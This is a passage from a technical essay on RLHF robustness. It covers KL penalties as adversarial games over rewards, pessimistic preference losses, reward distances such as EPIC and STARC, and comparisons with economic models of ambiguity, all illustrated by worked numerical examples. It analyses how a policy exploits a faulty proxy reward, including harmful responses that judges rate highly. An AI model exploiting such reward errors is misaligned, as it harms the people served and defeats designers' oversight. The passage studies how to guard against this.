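A counterexample in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) has four responses with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the first and second responses, and the remaining one is between the second and third. The second response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison despite being worse. When it does, the best-fitting reward can rate both of the worst responses above the best one, and the probability of this stays at or above 13% however large the dataset grows. The fitted reward predicts almost every comparison in the data well, yet the policy trained on it earns a full point less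 than the best response would. If the policy instead allows for uncertainty in the fit, its error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, build such an allowance from an adversary who pays for fitting the data badly. Divided by their weight η, the objective is

max over π, min over r of { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) + L(r)/η }.

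L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences if r is the true reward. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which response y beats response z with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))). The baseline policy b, for example the distribution of preferred responses in the data, is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

The coefficient 1/η plays the same role as θ, and the reference is the distribution of people's answers. With plentiful data, the amount by which L(r) exceeds its minimum is the average KL divergence from the distribution of actual answers to the distribution that r predicts. The reference is the first argument of this divergence, whereas it is the second in a belief or policy penalty.

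In the three-response example, lowering C's score from 3 to −5 adds 5.9 nats to the loss for each comparison in which C beat B. If the data compare only A with B, the same change doesn't affect the loss, and the adversary can lower C's score to the minimum the designers allow.

This game looks hard to solve, but Liu and colleagues reduce it to a single training loss:

1. If the set of candidate rewards is suitably regular (any convex set of bounded rewards on finitely many responses will do), the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so the adversary can move first.
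2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the tilted policy π_r ∝ π0·exp(r/β), and its penalised value is β log Z_r, where Z_r is the rescaling constant.
3. Rearranging the tilt expresses the reward through its own policy: r = β log(π_r/π0) + β log Z_r.
4. Substituting this for r cancels the terms in Z_r and leaves, apart from a constant,

min over π of { −β·E_b[log π] + L(β log(π/π0))/η }.

The first term, which comes from the adversary over rewards, is an ordinary imitation loss that falls as the policy assigns higher probability to the baseline's responses. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

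Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the best response beats the middle one. Any policy that never gives the middle response minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the worst response half the time. When the imitation loss is added, only the policy that always gives the best response minimises the combined loss. Liu and colleagues also report that the combined loss gave better results than DPO when training two series of open chat models.

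The theorem limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any target policy. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, provided the data cover the target policy. Its main attraction is that the data need not cover every bad response. However, the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. With a range of 8, as in the example, that factor is about 8.9 million, and the bound is no better than the trivial limit of 8 until N reaches several hundred billion. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It therefore supports the form of the loss more than any particular level of safety.

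### The policy that a reward induces

The third step of that reduction suggests another way to define divergence from a reference reward r0. Each reward function r has a tilted policy π_r, and a policy is a distribution, so we could use KL(π_r‖π_r0).

This definition is legitimate, but the divergence it gives depends on β and π0 as much as on the rewards. The table shows the divergence of the "wrong" reward from the proxy in the three-response example.

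| β | Reference probability of C | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

The two reward functions differ by 8 points on C in every row. When the reference policy almost never gives C, this difference barely affects what the tilted policies do, so the divergence between them is nearly zero. Limiting this divergence therefore limits behaviour, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a reference policy. Designers cannot use it to measure how wrong the reward might be about responses that the policy does not yet give, which is the problem that led them to a reference reward.

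In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) place a reference distribution in the reward model's internal representation. They observed that responses which exploit the reward model lie far from the fine-tuned model's responses in that representation. Their method penalises this distance, and they prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the same representation. It gives the policy more freedom over wording than a token-level KL penalty does. But the reference is still a set of past responses, so this penalty also measures departure from earlier behaviour, as represented in the reward model.

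### A ball around the reward, without KL

Designers can also drop KL and consider every reward function within some distance of the reference. Gadot and colleagues solve the case in which the adversary picks any reward within a radius α of the reference, measured by an L_p norm. The worst-case return is then

return under the reference reward − α·‖d‖_q,

where d is the policy's occupancy measure, which Laidlaw and colleagues also use, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For single responses, d is just the policy π. The adversary lowers rewards most where the policy goes most often, so the robust policy spreads itself out.

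In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use a ball of this kind for language models. They start with distributions over rewards and measure the distance between two distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance). Because expected reward depends only on each response's mean score, their problem reduces to one over a norm ball around the proxy scores. They argue that designers should minimise worst-case regret rather than maximise worst-case value. Regret is the gap in expected reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward.

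The three-response example shows how much these choices matter. The smallest ball around the proxy that contains the "wrong" reward has a radius of 8, whichever norm we use. The last two rows don't involve a ball because they consider only the example's two reward functions.

| Criterion and set of rewards | Shares of A, B and C | Utility if the proxy is right | Utility if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
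| Worst value, every score may be off by 8 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | −5.00 |
| Worst value, errors may total 8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| Worst regret, errors may total 8 | 0.17, 0.29, 0.54 | 1.92 | −2.42 |
| Worst value, two rewards only | 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst regret, two rewards only | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the adversary lowers all three scores by 8. This doesn't change how policies compare, so the "robust" policy is the one that simply maximizes the proxy. In the second and third rows, the policy hedges against errors in A and B, although the designers know those scores are correct, because a ball can't express that knowledge. Listing the two plausible rewards works far better than drawing a ball around one of them, but only if the list is complete.

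Regret also makes the policy less conservative, because missing a good response counts as a loss, just like giving a bad one. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule when the proxy ranks the responses correctly. The table shows the same result when the ranking is correct and the opposite result when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a small proxy reward model and used a separate, larger reward model for the gold score. The regret rule reached a peak gold improvement of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for the value rule. The advantage over GRPO is modest, and measuring it at the peak is favourable because developers without a gold model would not know when to stop training. They also used a stronger reward model to set the initial radius.

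They add no KL penalty, and at the peak the policy was about 32 nats from its starting point. The method still uses KL divergence, since the radius grows with the policy's divergence from π0. The Donsker–Varadhan formula motivates this rule because it implies that the proxy's average error can grow with that divergence.

### Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

An adversary who wastes a budget on lowering every score equally is a symptom of a general problem. Many reward functions that look different lead to the same behaviour, and a sensible distance should treat them as the same. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe three harmless changes:

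- adding a constant to every reward;
- multiplying every reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount factor.

Shaping gives an agent credit for reaching a promising state and takes the credit back when the agent leaves it. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth change, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping its expected value fixed. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

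Ordinary distances between rewards do not account for this. A reward is far from the same reward multiplied by a thousand, even though both rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by the corresponding negative number gives two rewards that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that encode the same preferences and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward when the other is true is at most a constant times K times the distance, where K measures how much more often some transition occurs under the optimal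 policies than in the chosen set.

The factor K matters because it can be very large even when the distance is small. In the three-response example, the distance between the proxy and the "wrong" reward is 0.80 if responses come from the reference policy. If that policy gave C only once in a million responses, the distance would fall to 0.014, but K would rise to a million, because the policy that maximises the proxy always gives C. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a further difficulty with EPIC, whose standard form needs the learned reward's values on transitions outside its training data, where those values are least reliable.

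STARC distances also remove the fourth kind of change, then divide each reward by its size before comparing the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policy B has at least as much proxy reward as policy A, switching from A to B lowers the true return by at most a constant times the STARC distance, as a fraction of the full range of true returns. A policy trained with RLHF has at least as much proxy reward as π0, so this bound limits how much true return training can lose. They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that whenever the distance is large, some pair of policies has high regret.

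In 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been zero, and the estimated distance to the negated reward was only 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to use in a bound.

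Scaling the reward is no longer harmless once there is a policy penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which raised C's share from 14.9% to 72% in the example. Yet EPIC and STARC both put the doubled proxy at distance zero from the original. Reward distances were designed for comparing policies by their returns, and they don't measure how strongly a KL-penalised system will optimise the reward.

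The measures developers usually report are weaker still. Suppose the proxy is wrong about C. The proxy's average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.08, and it ranks 89% of pairs of different responses correctly. Yet the policy that maximises it always gives C and loses 6 points compared with always giving B. Making C rarer under the reference policy would push the average error towards zero, but the loss would stay the same. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce better language models.

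### What evidence could correct a reward belief

A wrong reward function can remain uncorrected after any amount of experience unless someone judges the responses on which it is wrong, because responses do not come with labels giving their true utility. By contrast, an economist whose growth forecast is wrong will eventually see growth figures that contradict it.

Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states. Its user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward is highest for X, then Z, then Y. The agent goes to X, as its user wants. If X later becomes unreachable, it goes to Z, the state its user likes least. Both rankings produce the same behaviour while X is reachable, so watching the agent during that time cannot reveal which ranking it learned.

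The two rewards in the three-response example are also rival extensions, because they agree about A and B and differ only about C. If the record contains only comparisons of A with B, the detection error probability stays at one half however many comparisons there are, and the method that sets θ by what the data could have ruled out gives no answer. Random pairs from the reference policy help slightly, since 2% of them compare C with something else, but a set of 100 pairs still has a 14% chance of containing no such comparison.

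Asking about C deliberately is far more efficient. If a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers B to C, that answer raises the probability that the proxy is wrong from 5% to 31%, and B then has the higher expected utility. A second such answer raises the probability to 79%. Designers who can identify where their candidate rewards disagree should therefore spend their labelling budget there rather than on more samples of ordinary behaviour.

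Agreement between reward models is a poor substitute for relevant data. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar learned rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at the same result. That is reasonable where the methods had relevant data. But if every model learned only from comparisons of A with B, their agreement about C reflects the similar way they extrapolate.

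Direct comparison fails when the judge cannot see the harm in C. The judge then prefers C to B, and a single such answer from the judge cuts the probability of "wrong" from 5% to 0.015%. At θ = 1, C's robust value rises from −2.01 to 2.64, and the cautious planner starts giving C. The belief penalty does not prevent this, because it starts from a belief already updated on the misleading answer.

The adversary can use only the candidates that the designers list, so the remedy is to add a third, in which C looks good to judges but does harm. Suppose the designers give it 1 percentage point of the 5% they put on "wrong". Comparisons that C wins never count against this candidate, so its probability stays at about 1% however many there are, and at θ = 1 C is still worth −0.47, below B. Only another kind of evidence, such as following up what happened to people who received C, could raise or lower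 that probability.

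## Which guarantees can be converted from one kind to another

Because the same identity solves every KL-penalised problem, a penalty around one kind of reference can sometimes give a guarantee that belongs to another. For RLHF, the most attractive conversion is from policy to reward. If keeping a model near π0 also protected it against errors in the reward model, developers would get that protection from a penalty many already use. Researchers have proved a theorem of this form, but in the three-response example it does not protect against the error that makes C harmful.

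### A policy penalty as a game over rewards

Suppose an adversary may replace the proxy reward r with r − Δr, so that a positive Δr lowers a response's reward and a negative one raises it. Then for every policy π,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = min over Δr of E_π[r − Δr], subject to E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1.

The left side is the RLHF objective. The right side is the policy's expected reward after the worst change the adversary may make. The rewards r − Δr that satisfy the condition form the robust set. The proof has three steps:

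1. Apply the maximum form of the variational identity with Δr as the score and π0 as the reference. It gives E_π[Δr] − β·KL(π‖π0) ≤ β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].
2. If Δr satisfies the condition, the right side is at most zero, so the change costs the policy at most β·KL(π‖π0).
3. The change Δr = β log(π/π0) costs exactly that much, and the condition allows it because E_π0[π/π0] = 1.

A policy that maximises the RLHF objective therefore also maximises its worst-case reward over the robust set. Mathematicians call this relation convex duality.

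Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved a version for single decisions, in which the adversary may subtract any costs it likes but pays a penalty that grows exponentially with them. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to decisions over many steps and to a much wider class of penalties. The robust set in the form used here comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. (The first and last of these papers write 1/β for the price that is β here.)

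In the three-response example with β = 1, the adversary makes the following changes.

| Response | Proxy reward | Adversary's change | Worst-case reward | True utility if the proxy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.297 | 0.297 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.703 | 0.297 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2.703 | 0.297 | −5 |

All three responses end up with the same reward, so the agent is indifferent between them. Ortega and Lee prove that this always happens at the solution and note that it is a familiar property of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If one response had a higher reward than the others, the agent would give it more often, and the adversary would then gain by cutting its reward further.

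The worst-case column also shows that the penalty hedges against an adversary that can make C no better than A, but never harmful. Husain and colleagues prove that the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. But when that reward is the same for every response, every policy is optimal for it, including one that always gives C.

The adversary behaves similarly in a small simulation by Brekelmans and colleagues, where an agent crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. The condition applies separately in every state, so the adversary can lower the reward for one action only if it raises the reward for another action there.

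### Which reward errors the penalty covers

If the adversary changes nothing, E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] is already 1, so lowering C's reward alone, by any amount, breaks the condition. The exponential gives large cuts extra weight, so E_π0[Δr] cannot be positive. Every reward in the robust set therefore gives the reference policy an average at least as high as the proxy does.

Suppose a reward model overrates some responses that the reference policy can give and underrates none. The true reward is then outside the robust set at every β. The example has this kind of error, with Δr equal to 8 for C and zero for A and B. At β = 1,

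E_π0[exp(Δr)] = 0.99 + 0.01·e⁸ ≈ 30.8,

far above the limit of 1. Raising β enlarges the robust set, but not enough. As β grows without bound, the condition approaches E_π0[Δr] ≤ 0, and the true reward fails even that, because the reference policy earns 0.12 under the proxy and 0.04 under the true reward.

A guarantee remains for errors outside the set, but it needs a correction. The first step of the proof holds for any Δr, so

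E_π[r − Δr] ≥ E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].

The table applies this to the optimal policy at several values of β, assuming that the proxy is wrong about C.

| β | Guaranteed reward inside the robust set | E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] for the real error | Floor after the correction | Actual true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.54 | −0.68 | −0.07 |
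| 1 | 0.30 | 30.8 | −3.13 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 88,862 | −4.84 | −3.48 |

The second column could badly mislead someone who read it alone. As the penalty weakens, the guaranteed reward rises because the guarantee covers a smaller set of errors, while the true utility falls.

The correction can be small for milder errors. If the proxy is wrong about C on only 5% of prompts, as q suggests, its average error on C is 0.4 points. The correction at β = 1 is then 0.005, which gives a lower bound of 0.29 when the actual average is 0.57. But the designers can't calculate the correction without first estimating how wrong the proxy is.

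The penalty doesn't supply that estimate, because β and π0 alone determine which changes the adversary may make. Those changes would stay the same even if developers collected ten times as many preference comparisons or found out that C is harmful. The objective of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, penalizes the adversary for contradicting recorded preferences, so new data change what the adversary can do.

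Under the KL penalty, the adversary can cut the reward of a response y by at most β log(1/π0(y)), which at β = 1 is 0.1 for A, 2.4 for B and 4.6 for C. The limit is loosest for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A reward model has probably seen few of those, so allowing larger cuts there is sensible as a rough guess about where reward errors are largest. But the error of 8 points on C exceeds the limit of 4.6.

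Husain and colleagues tested whether a policy penalty helps when the training reward is wrong. They used soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, on two simulated control tasks. In one, which required swinging up a pendulum, they added about 5 points to the training reward wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. On both tasks, agents with a moderate bonus earned more true reward than agents with none, but too large a bonus hurt performance.

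The duality theorem can't explain the improvement, because the altered rewards only overrated what the agent did, so the true reward lay outside the robust set. The experiment better supports a simpler explanation, that an agent exploits a faulty reward less when something stops it from optimising that reward fully.

### Starting from the errors

If the robust set of a KL penalty doesn't contain the errors that worry the designers, they can choose the errors first and derive a penalty from them. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that this works whenever the environment's transitions are known. For a chosen set D of possible reductions in reward, the penalty is

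max over Δr in D of E_π[Δr],

which is the largest expected loss that any error in the set could cause. They also show that planning with such a penalty takes no longer, in order of magnitude, than ordinary planning.

In the example, suppose the designers trust the scores for A and B but think C's may be up to 8 points too high. The right penalty is then 8·π(C), which does not involve π0, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward always gives B. For the policy trained with β = 1, which gives C 14.9% of the time, this penalty comes to 1.19, compared with a KL penalty of 0.33. The difference of 0.86 equals the gap between the guaranteed reward of 0.30 and the true utility of −0.56.

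A penalty can also correspond to more than one robust set. Derman and colleagues associate a KL penalty with the set of rewards that are at least as high as the worst-case reward for every response, which in the example means at least 0.297 for each of A, B and C. This set excludes the proxy, which gives A zero. Brekelmans and colleagues derive a larger set that includes the proxy. Both sets have the same worst case, so they give the policy the same guaranteed value. A safety argument that cites "the robust set" needs to specify which one.

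Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, also work backwards from errors. They study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions. Up to a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty around a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. They prove that for any set of candidate rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy training gives the most robust policy. This result has limited practical use because that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so designers would have to solve the robust problem before they could write the reward down.

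Their approximate method avoids this circularity. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for maximising each action's lowest score across the candidates. All of this assumes that the designers can list the candidates, which a reference reward also requires.

### Why an entropy bonus seemed to reduce robustness

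Eysenbach and Levine drew two surprising conclusions from their version of the duality theorem for rewards: a maximum-entropy policy is not robust to the reward it is trained on, and a larger entropy bonus can make a policy robust to fewer rewards. Taken alone, these conclusions would mean that designers who raise the penalty to gain robustness are making a mistake.

Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to the missing reference policy. With an entropy bonus, the adversary's condition for n actions is

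Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1,

with no π0 in the sum. Leaving the reward unchanged makes the sum equal to n, so the original reward breaks the condition. A uniform reference policy gives each term a weight of 1/n, which brings the total back to 1 and the original reward back into the set. With the reference included, a stronger penalty gives a larger robust set.

A two-action problem from Eysenbach and Levine, with rewards of 2 and 1, shows the effect. With a coefficient of 1, the best entropy-regularised value is 2.31. That is more than either reward, so the "worst case" must involve higher rewards than the original ones. With a KL penalty around a uniform policy, the value is 1.62, and the trained policy is the same. The two robust sets differ only by a shift of β log n in every reward, and the guaranteed values differ by the same amount.

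Both theorems are correct, but a robust set means little without its floor, because a developer can make the set look larger or smaller by adding a constant to the objective, without changing what the system does.

### From a policy penalty to errors in the world model

A more ambitious conversion would turn a policy penalty into protection against a wrong model of the environment, the problem robust control was first developed to address. Eysenbach and Levine prove a theorem of this kind, but only for a system trained on a different reward from the one the guarantee covers.

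Let R(s,a) be the reward that the designers care about, which must be positive, and let an episode last T steps. The designers train on the pessimistic reward

r̄(s,a) = (1/T)·log R(s,a) + H(next state | s,a),

where H is the entropy of the next state. If J is the policy's maximum-entropy objective for r̄ in the training environment, then its expected total reward under R is at least T·exp(J) in every environment within a certain robust set.

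The proof reduces the problem to the one about rewards. Taking logarithms makes a change in transition probabilities, from p to p̃, act like a reduction of log(p/p̃) in reward. The adversary chooses these reductions within a budget, and duality converts the budget into an entropy bonus. Each use of logarithms loses some precision, so the result is a lower bound, whereas the theorem for rewards gives an equality.

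The pessimistic reward can change behaviour drastically. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps, where one action always earns a reward of 100 and the other 1, and neither affects what happens next. Taking the logarithm of the reward and dividing by 100 shrinks the gap between the actions from 99 to 0.046. With the theorem's entropy coefficient of 1, the agent then picks the better action only 51% of the time. The second term of r̄ is also awkward because it rewards the agent for entering unpredictable situations and requires designers to know how unpredictable each one is. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this is hard to estimate unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

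The robust set also depends on the policy. It contains the environments p̃ for which

E[ Σ_t log Σ_{a′,s′} p(s′|s_t,a′)/p̃(s′|s_t,a′) ] ≤ ε,

where the expectation is over the states that the policy visits in training. As training changes the policy, it changes the set, so designers can't specify in advance which environments they want covered. They learn what the policy is robust to only after they have trained it.

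Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget ε is at least T times the policy's entropy, and they recommend a larger entropy bonus to increase it. But this lower limit is too small to guarantee that the set contains even the training environment. An unchanged environment makes every ratio equal to 1, so with 2 actions and 10 possible next states it uses log 20 = 3.0 nats of the budget per step, while the policy's entropy is at most log 2 = 0.69 nats. The proof assumes that an unchanged environment fits within any positive budget, which is false in this case, so the proof seems to need a further condition.

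In RLHF, a KL penalty around π0 is the same as an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π0(y). For single responses with β = 1, the theorem therefore guarantees robustness for the reward π0(y)·exp(r(y)), provided that all responses have equally predictable consequences. In the three-response example, this reward is 0.90 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.20 for C. It ranks A highest because the original model gave A most often, which has little to do with the true utilities.

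The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst way to shift the hole. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts both agents failed.

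These agents seem to have trained on the tasks' ordinary rewards, so the results show that varied behaviour is useful but do not test the bound. The variety also came from a uniform reference policy, and a language model that gives A 90% of the time would supply much less.

Eysenbach and Levine note that their robust set differs from the KL sets common in earlier work, and that maximum-entropy training may not be robust to those KL sets. Their theorem therefore can't replace the Hansen–Sargent guarantee, which covers every model within a given divergence of q.

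### Why uncertain transitions need another term

Derman and colleagues prove that an ordinary policy penalty accounts for uncertainty about rewards only. When transitions are uncertain too, the matching penalty contains a further term that depends on the value function (the expected future reward from each state).

The harm from a wrong transition probability depends on where the system ends up. Suppose an agent calls a software tool that its designers expect to fail 1% of the time, but it actually fails 10% of the time. If a failure lowers the reward by 10 points, the error lowers expected reward by 0.9. If a failure lowers it by 1,000 points, the error lowers expected reward by 90. The agent's KL divergence from π0 is the same in both cases, so no penalty that depends only on the policy can match the loss in both.

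With both terms included, the penalised value exactly equals the robust value, a result that *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates. The equivalence starts from an uncertainty set that the designers choose and centre on their best model of the environment. It lets them find a robust plan with less computation, but they still have to decide how wrong the model might be. The missing term matters little for RLHF on single responses, but designers can't ignore it for agents that act over many steps.

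### From the belief inequality to a floor on true utility

The conversion in the opposite direction is more useful for safety. The general inequality behind the Hansen–Sargent floor holds for responses as well as for states of the world. With π0 as the reference and the true utility u as the score, it becomes

E_π[u] ≥ −θ log E_π0[exp(−u/θ)] − θ·KL(π‖π0).

Here θ is only a number in a calculation, so it need not equal the β used in training.

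Suppose again that the proxy is wrong about C, so the true utilities are 0, 1 and −5, and consider all policies within 0.333 nats of π0. Setting θ = 1, to match β, gives a floor of −1.22 on true utility. The best choice, θ ≈ 1.70, raises the floor to −0.79. A policy that gives A 79.0% of the time, B 4.4% and C 16.6% reaches this floor. The policy trained with β = 1 has a true utility of −0.56, so it does nearly three quarters of the maximum damage possible at its KL divergence.

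This calculation doesn't use the proxy reward, so the floor holds however badly the reward model fails and whatever happens in training, as long as the measured divergence is right. For a fixed θ, the inequality also holds when averaged over prompts, so an average KL value gives a floor on average utility, but not on utility for each prompt.

The designers must instead know how bad the reference policy's worst outcomes are and how often they occur. The next table shows how much the floor depends on this at a fixed 0.333 nats.

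| What the designers establish about the reference policy | Floor on true utility |
|---|---|
| It gives C 1% of the time, and C is worth −5 | −0.79 |
| It gives C 1% of the time, and C is worth −50 | −8.4 |
| As in the first row, plus a one-in-a-million disaster worth −1,000 | −35 |
| Its average utility is 0.04, and no response is worth less than −5 or more than 1 | −2.41 |

The disaster in the third row lowers the reference policy's average utility by only 0.001, so an evaluation of average quality would miss it. Yet a policy within 0.333 nats of the reference policy can raise the disaster's probability to 3.5%, which is enough to make the floor useless. An auditor would have to sample about three million responses from the reference policy to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once. If harms are heavy-tailed under π0, the expected exponential is infinite and there is no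 floor.

The last row uses less information. By Pinsker's inequality, an average utility can shift by at most the range of utilities times √(KL/2), so designers who can't estimate how often bad outcomes happen can still use a limit on how bad they can be. That limit might come from the system's circumstances, such as having no access to money or dangerous equipment. This version also works for the disaster, but the floor drops to about −408 because Pinsker's inequality doesn't account for how rare the disaster is.

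The floor also weakens quickly as the divergence grows. At 4.61 nats or more, a policy can give C every time, so the floor is −5, the worst utility in the example. Several published experiments allow 10 nats or more. At that divergence, the floor is no better than the worst outcome that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 responses. The conversion is valid at any divergence, but it is useful to designers only when the policy stays close to π0 and they understand π0's rare failures.

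### The conversions side by side

The last two rows of the table follow from the earlier results on reference rewards and reference beliefs.

| Starting point | Guarantee wanted | Does it convert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty around π0 | The best worst-case reward over the robust set | Yes | Convex duality makes the two objectives equal |
| KL penalty around π0 | Protection when the reward model only overrates responses | Only with a correction | The true reward is outside the robust set at every β, and the correction requires an estimate of the error |
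| A chosen set of reward errors | A policy penalty that covers them | Yes, if transitions are known | The penalty is the largest expected loss over the set, which is usually not a KL divergence |
| Entropy bonus | Protection against a wrong model of the environment | Under conditions | The system must train on a pessimistic reward, and the robust set depends on the policy |
| KL penalty around π0, with the ordinary reward | The same protection | No | The cost of a wrong transition depends on the value of the states it leads to |
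| General inequality for beliefs | A floor on true utility near π0 | Under conditions | Designers must measure the divergence and know how bad π0's rare outcomes are |
| KL penalty around a distribution over rewards | A floor on expected reward | Yes | The distribution is a reference belief |
| KL penalty around q | A limit on changes in behaviour | No | The planner can choose always to give B, 2.41 nats from π0, without paying for the distance |

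## Where reasoning from economics misleads about RLHF

Economists analysed KL penalties around beliefs before developers used KL penalties to train language models. Five conclusions about RLHF drawn from their results each fail in a small worked example, though part of each is worth keeping. These conclusions are tempting because carrying the results over seems to need only a change of symbols.

### "RLHF is ambiguity-averse"

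An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown ones, as most people do with Ellsberg's urns. Multiplier preferences describe such a person using an expected payoff and a KL penalty, and the RLHF objective also combines these two terms. The duality theorem seems to show that RLHF produces ambiguity-averse policies, because a policy that maximises the RLHF objective also maximises its worst-case reward over a robust set. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that a regularised agent implicitly hedges against an adversary.

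We can compare the two formulas by applying both to the proxy scores in the three-response example, with π0 as the reference distribution and a penalty of 1 per nat.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Hansen–Sargent formula, −log E_π0[exp(−r)] | 0.069 |
| Average proxy reward of π0 | 0.12 |
| RLHF optimum, log E_π0[exp(r)] | 0.297 |
| Proxy reward of the trained policy, before subtracting the penalty | 0.63 |

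The Hansen–Sargent formula gives the reference distribution a value below its average, while the RLHF formula gives a value above it. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient to 0.5 widens the gap between the two values, which become 0.046 and 0.86 respectively.

RLHF benefits from spread in the scores. If all three responses scored 0.12, the RLHF optimum would be only 0.12, because training would have no better response to favor. A multiplier planner, by contrast, would prefer a certain 0.12 to the actual mixture of scores.

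The difference comes from who controls the distribution. Ortega and Braun point out that the same tilt towards high scores describes a rational actor if the distribution is over actions, and an extremely optimistic observer if it is over observations. The trained policy is a distribution over actions. It actually gives C 14.9% of the time and earns a proxy reward of 0.63, so these figures don't reflect a false belief about the odds.

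This also explains how the worst case in the duality theorem can exceed the reference average. The theorem's adversary lowers the trained policy's reward from 0.63 to 0.297. It cannot push the best achievable reward below 0.12, because every reward function in the robust set gives π0 an average of at least 0.12 and the system can always stay at π0, so the adversary can at most cancel the gain from training. RLHF is therefore cautious compared with its proxy score but still optimistic compared with sampling from the reference policy.

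Ordinary RLHF is neutral towards ambiguity about the reward when tested by keeping the average fixed and changing only the uncertainty. The policy trained on expected utility under q with β = 1 gives C 10.5% of the time, and it would do the same if C were certain to be worth its average of 2.60. A belief penalty with θ = 2 lowers the share to 1.3%, but only when C's value is uncertain.

The KL penalty provides caution only by limiting how far the policy can pursue the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues call it a "last-resort hedge", since the system still maximises the same faulty reward, but over a smaller set of policies.

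### "β can be calibrated like θ"

Economists can choose θ using detection error probabilities, which measure how hard it is to tell the adversary's model from the reference belief. Since β, like θ, is a penalty per nat of KL divergence, one might choose it by how hard it is to tell the trained policy from π0.

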